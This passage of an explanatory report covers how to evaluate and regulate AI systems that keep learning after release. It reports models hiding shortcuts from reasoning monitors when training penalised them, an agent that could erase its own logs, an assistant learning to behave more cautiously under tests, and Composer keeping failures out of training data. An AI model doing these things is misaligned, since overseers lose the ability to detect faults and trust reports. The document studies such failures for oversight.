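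The cause of an update is often more informative than its size. If an agent's memory log lists the task and feedback that led to each note, a reviewer who traces a bad refund to one note can look for every other note that came from the same kind of rating. Leest and colleagues' method relies on similar records, such as whether a database operation succeeded for a particular customer. Without these records, a failed operation can look the same as a drop in listening.

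Developers can use saved versions to find out when a fault began. Composer's fastest schedule, a new version every five hours, produces 144 versions in a 30-day month. A developer can find the first faulty version in at most eight tests by testing the middle version and then repeatedly halving the remaining range. This assumes that the fault persists once it appears and that the test can detect it. The developer can then restore the last good version.

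Restoring an earlier version, like a reset, also discards useful learning. It doesn't retract messages the system has already sent, and the restored model may still use a memory file that contains the bad advice. Detailed logs take up storage and may contain users' private data. An agent that can edit its own log could accidentally or deliberately remove the evidence, so the log has to be stored where the agent doesn't have permission to change it.

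### Measurements kept out of training

Training improves whatever score it uses, sometimes by making faults harder to detect with that score, so an overseer needs some measurements that don't influence training. One candidate is the reasoning that many models write before they answer, which may include an explicit mention of a shortcut the model is taking.

A small Google training run, not part of any production model, shows what can happen when training acts on the reasoning itself. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

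During training, mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61 percent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that training pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention fewer of its shortcuts.

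As a rough illustration, suppose there were 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, matching the 26 percent rise. A monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned in its reasoning would have counted 89 at the start and 80 at the end. That drop would have looked like an improvement, although unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11 to 46.

This is one of the closest AI equivalents of a controller that removes a fault's visible effect, although it happened during training, not deployment. Kaplan cites a similar result from a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model whenever another model found signs of misbehaviour in its written reasoning. The penalised model learned to keep misbehaving while its reasoning looked innocent.

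Developers who keep a measurement out of training give up the most direct way to correct what it reveals, though they can still investigate the cause and change the task or the reward. The measurement can also still influence training indirectly. Suppose each faulty version has a 10 percent chance of passing a safety check by luck, and a developer keeps producing slightly different versions until one passes. After ten attempts, the chance that at least one faulty version has passed is about 65 percent. Selecting versions by the check has a similar effect to training on it. A record of how many versions failed would help readers judge how strong the evidence from a pass is, and a second check that the developer rarely uses would provide better evidence.

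### Testing how a system changes over time

All these methods compare versions that already exist. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying the whole course of a system's learning, which they call its trajectory. Two systems might pass the same test today even though one is stable and the other is slowly becoming less safe.

The proposal has two parts. Before release, evaluators would put the system in a sandbox, a controlled environment with simulated users and tasks, and let it learn over many sessions. Some simulated users would behave normally and others would try to corrupt the system. Evaluators would pause learning at intervals to measure the system's abilities and tendencies. After release, a predictive monitor trained on records from these sessions would forecast how a deployed copy was likely to change, with an accurate estimate of the forecast's uncertainty.

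A sandbox run can be too short to reveal a fault. The customer service agent in Shao and colleagues' experiment was stable until round 60 of 100 and then became unsafe. A 50-round test would have missed the change, however often the evaluators measured the agent's behavior.

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two obstacles from the mathematics of changing systems, one of which is chaos, where tiny differences grow until prediction becomes impossible. A gap between two copies of a system that grows by 10 percent a session is 117 times as large after 50 sessions, while one that shrinks by 10 percent a session falls to half a percent of its original size. They therefore suggest that developers look for update rules that make such differences shrink.

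The other obstacle is that a system may settle into any of several lasting patterns of behaviour, depending on its early experience. If every sandbox run ends in a good pattern, the runs provide little information about the patterns they never reached. For example, if 2 percent of deployed copies would end up in a harmful pattern, there is a 13 percent chance that none of 100 independent, realistic sandbox runs would reach it. An adversary could steer copies into that pattern much more often than 2 percent of the time.

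Researchers already repeat all their tests after every update to systems that learn a few well-defined tasks. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that this is impossible for a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user, because there would be too many copies and too many tasks to test. They also argue against relying on output filters alone, which can still catch clearly harmful answers but may miss new abilities and tendencies or detect them too late.

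They also accept that every general-purpose learning system may be too unpredictable for their approach, and they leave the question to experiments on today's systems. If some prove predictable enough, developers could favour those designs and add a mechanism that pauses learning or restores an earlier version when a forecast looks bad.

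## Approving systems that go on changing

A safety test describes the version the testers examined. Regulators and customers rely on the result for as long as the system is in use, which makes sense only if the system stays the same or someone has shown that its changes do no harm.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant to show how an evaluation result could become outdated. The assistant passes its tests and then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, so it gains knowledge of how to exploit them that it lacked when evaluators measured its abilities. Other users object when it refuses a request, and because most of them have honest reasons, it learns to give way. It may also learn to recognise the formal style of a test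 and behave more cautiously during one.

Complying whenever users object would also remove an error signal. Suppose 95 of every 100 users who object have a legitimate purpose. Complying satisfies all 100, including the five who don't, so feedback based on satisfaction records no mistakes.

The post proposes limits on how far a deployed model may move from its tested state, with a new evaluation whenever it passes them. It also suggests logging what the model has learned, separating the parts that hold safety behaviour from the parts that learn, and continuous certification, in which regulators can watch the model's behaviour as it changes. It describes none of these as fully developed, and earlier experiments suggest problems with two of them. A limit on movement would have to measure behaviour, because elastic weight consolidation kept Llama's important weights near their original values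 and the model was still unsafe after mathematics training. Protecting some of the weights would not be enough either, because the agents in Shao and colleagues' experiments became unsafe through their notes while all their weights stayed fixed.

Another suggestion is to check after each update that the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still there. This might give a warning before the behaviour changes. But current methods describe a model at one moment, and researchers don't yet have mature ways to follow a mechanism through thousands of updates.

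In the keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (given in 2025 and 2026), Chan points out two problems with the obvious alternative, repeating the original tests after every update: current evaluations cost too much for this, and a model may overfit to tests it is given repeatedly. In one of the talk's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day.

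Chan looks for methods that might still work. One is to run classifiers during deployment, including ones that use little compute to read a model's internal activity. Another is metamorphic testing, which checks that an answer stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, and a tester can check this even after the laws have changed. However, a car that ran red lights at all hours would also pass. Chan says that nobody has yet applied these methods to continual learning and that they are probably not sufficient. Chan calls for evaluations that need few enough resources to run often and do not invite overfitting.

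Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, notes that some laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The amount used in training becomes a poor guide to a model's abilities if the model gains new ones in use. Legal responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Suppose a developer trains a model not to discriminate, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's daily use unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but is the least able of the three to detect it.

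Wilf-Townsend sets out options without choosing among them. Regulators could monitor models continuously, examine each user's copy, or restrict how developers allow models to change. Monitoring every copy would raise privacy problems. Wilf-Townsend acknowledges that this is partly speculative, because no general-purpose model yet updates its weights through everyday use. Medical regulators have already had to consider how to approve systems that keep changing.

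### Small losses that add up

A noninferiority trial tests whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. If regulators compare each new drug only with the last one they accepted, the small losses can add up, an effect known as bio-creep. Similarly, if each software update may be one point worse than the last, ten approved updates can lose ten points. At 144 releases a month, Composer's fastest schedule, a tolerance of a tenth of a point would allow a loss of 14 points in a month. Each update is compared with a version that may itself have declined, as happens in a monitor whose baseline keeps updating.

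In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this for diagnostic algorithms. They judged each algorithm by its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if it improved at least one of these figures over the reference version and lowered neither by more than five percentage points.

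In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Each proposal met the definition, but every two consecutive updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows the sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

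| Approval policy | Steadily declining proposals | Proposals that rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

When the proposed updates got worse over time, comparing each one only with the latest version produced bio-creep. The final algorithm would miss 285 of 1,000 sick patients, compared with 212 for the original. Comparing with the original prevented this, but it did badly in the other simulation, where the original was so poor that almost any later version looked acceptable. The algorithm could therefore lose most of its gains, because a fixed reference only guards against falling below the starting level.

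Comparing each new version with every approved version worked in both cases, because the new version then has to come within five points of the best one so far. A bad update could still pass by luck after repeated attempts, so the policy in the last row sets a budget of at most 0.2 expected bad approvals in any 15 consecutive steps. If the budget is spread evenly, each bad proposal has a little over a 1 percent chance of passing. A proposal's share returns to the budget once its tests are far enough in the past. In a variant, a developer can earn a larger budget by proving that a version is better than the previous benchmark.

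When every proposal was a large improvement, the strict policy's caution lowered average sensitivity over the whole simulation to 75.3 percent, compared with 79.0 percent when every update was approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon conclude that neither the strict policy nor its variant can limit errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

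Their guarantee also assumes that the patients and the data stay the same. In a simulation where the ranking of the versions kept changing, the strict policy averaged 68.7 percent sensitivity, worse than the 71.2 percent from never updating. This weakness matters because changing conditions are one of the main reasons to let a system adapt. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) studies approval policies for data that shift.

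### Approving the changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to approve only "locked" algorithms, which could not change without a new review. It now lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without applying again.

The current version is the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). It recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the plan should also specify how often updates will happen, whether they are automatic or manual, and whether they go to every device or only to some. A change that fails the plan's own criteria requires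 a new application. Healthcare Dive reports that every change must also stay within the device's intended use.

The manufacturer tests each update using methods the FDA has already reviewed, so much depends on which comparison the plan requires. One approved device, ContaCT, looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and had a sensitivity of 87 percent in its original evaluation. A plan to retrain such a device every three months might require each version's sensitivity to be no more than one percentage point below the last. Sensitivity could then fall to 83 percent in a year without violating the plan. Requiring each version to reach 87 percent on scans kept out of training would keep the standard fixed.

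In principle, the approach extends to devices that learn continuously. The first final version of the guidance considered them and asked for limits on automatic updates, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024). But in November 2024, an FDA official said that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, though it had authorised change plans through all three of its main routes to market. The plans it had authorised by then therefore covered devices that change only when the manufacturer releases an update.

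Britain is considering a broader reform. On 10 September 2026 an advisory body published the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026). The report, as quoted in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, finds that current approaches suit products that are "easier to reliably assess at a single point in time". It calls for regulation throughout a product's life. It also recommends continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). New products would receive authorisation in stages, an idea nicknamed the "L-plate" after the sign that British learner drivers display. The government has said it will respond to the recommendations separately.

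### European rules for systems that keep learning

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, partly because some continue to learn. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in regulated products.

Article 15(4) of the Act requires providers to design a learning system to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and to take suitable measures against any feedback loops that arise. For example, a hiring system might reject all applicants from a certain school and later retrain on the records of people who were hired. Those records would contain nobody from that school, so they could never show that the rejections were wrong.

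The wording is about biased outputs and doesn't clearly cover a monitor whose baseline adapts to a fault, or a model that learns to keep its failures out of the training data, as Composer did. Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. That requirement could cover these cases, but a provider would first have to notice the inconsistency.

Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. But changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documentation for the first assessment. This resembles the FDA's approach, except that for many high-risk uses the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outsider has to review the planned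 changes before release.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change the wording of either provision but postponed the high-risk requirements. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment did not postpone Article 43(4), but that rule has little practical effect until the requirements covered by an assessment apply.

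Most systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their designs change significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether months of learning would count as a design change, so a learning system released shortly before the deadline might stay outside the rules. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### NIST's proof and the case for constant updating

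In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof in support of replacing one-time security approval with continuous monitoring and updating. According to NIST, the proof shows that no fixed set of guardrails, the rules and filters that block forbidden requests, can withstand every prompt an attacker might devise. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true statement.

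The theorem concerns a checker *C*, a program that receives a statement *T* and a proposed proof *p*. It returns 1 only if the statement is true and the proof establishes it. For any such checker, some true statement satisfies:

$$C(T, p) \neq 1 \quad \text{for every } p$$

Vassilev uses the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *x* is a forbidden prompt. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. But there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to one makes another, so the statement must be true of some of them.

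Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for some prompt. A program could then try every forbidden prompt with every possible proof until the checker returned 1, and output that prompt. This program consists of fixed instructions plus the number *n*, which takes only about 20 bits to write when *n* is a million. If *n* is large enough, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits, yet it outputs a prompt that, according to the statement, no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the statement.

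The argument assumes that prompts can be any length and computing power is unlimited. A second theorem covers real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length.

The theorem proves less than the announcement suggests. The statement that the checker cannot confirm is about the length of computer programs, which is irrelevant to a guardrail's task of deciding whether a prompt is forbidden. The search in the proof already assumes that a program can list the forbidden prompts. The theorem also applies to a filter that blocks every prompt, which would be useless but impossible for an attacker to get past. If prompts have a limited length, a complete list of forbidden ones is possible in principle. The obstacle is its size, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>47</sup> ten-token prompts.

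The practical advice has better support from experience. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. NIST recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks and updating their guardrails against them, and that they prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make attacks require more resources than they are worth.

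Neither the paper nor the announcement discusses whether constant updating could hide faults. Updating need not hide them if people add a rule for each attack they discover, because they can still inspect the rules and use the old attacks as a frozen test set. The risk is greater if the guardrail is a classifier that developers retrain on recent attacks. It could stop detecting older ones, and if developers compare each version only with the previous one, the losses could build up, as in bio-creep.

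A guardrail can also compensate for a fault in the model behind it. Suppose the model refuses 90 of every 100 harmful requests and a filter blocks nine of the ten harmful answers that remain, so one gets through. Then an update weakens the model, and it refuses only 50. If developers improve the filter until it blocks 49 of the other 50 answers, one still gets through. Someone who counts only the harmful answers that reach users will see no change, although the model has become five times as likely to produce one. The fault would show in the number of answers the filter blocks, which rises from nine to 49, much as a controller's effort rises to compensate for a fault. Testing the model with the filter switched off would also reveal it.
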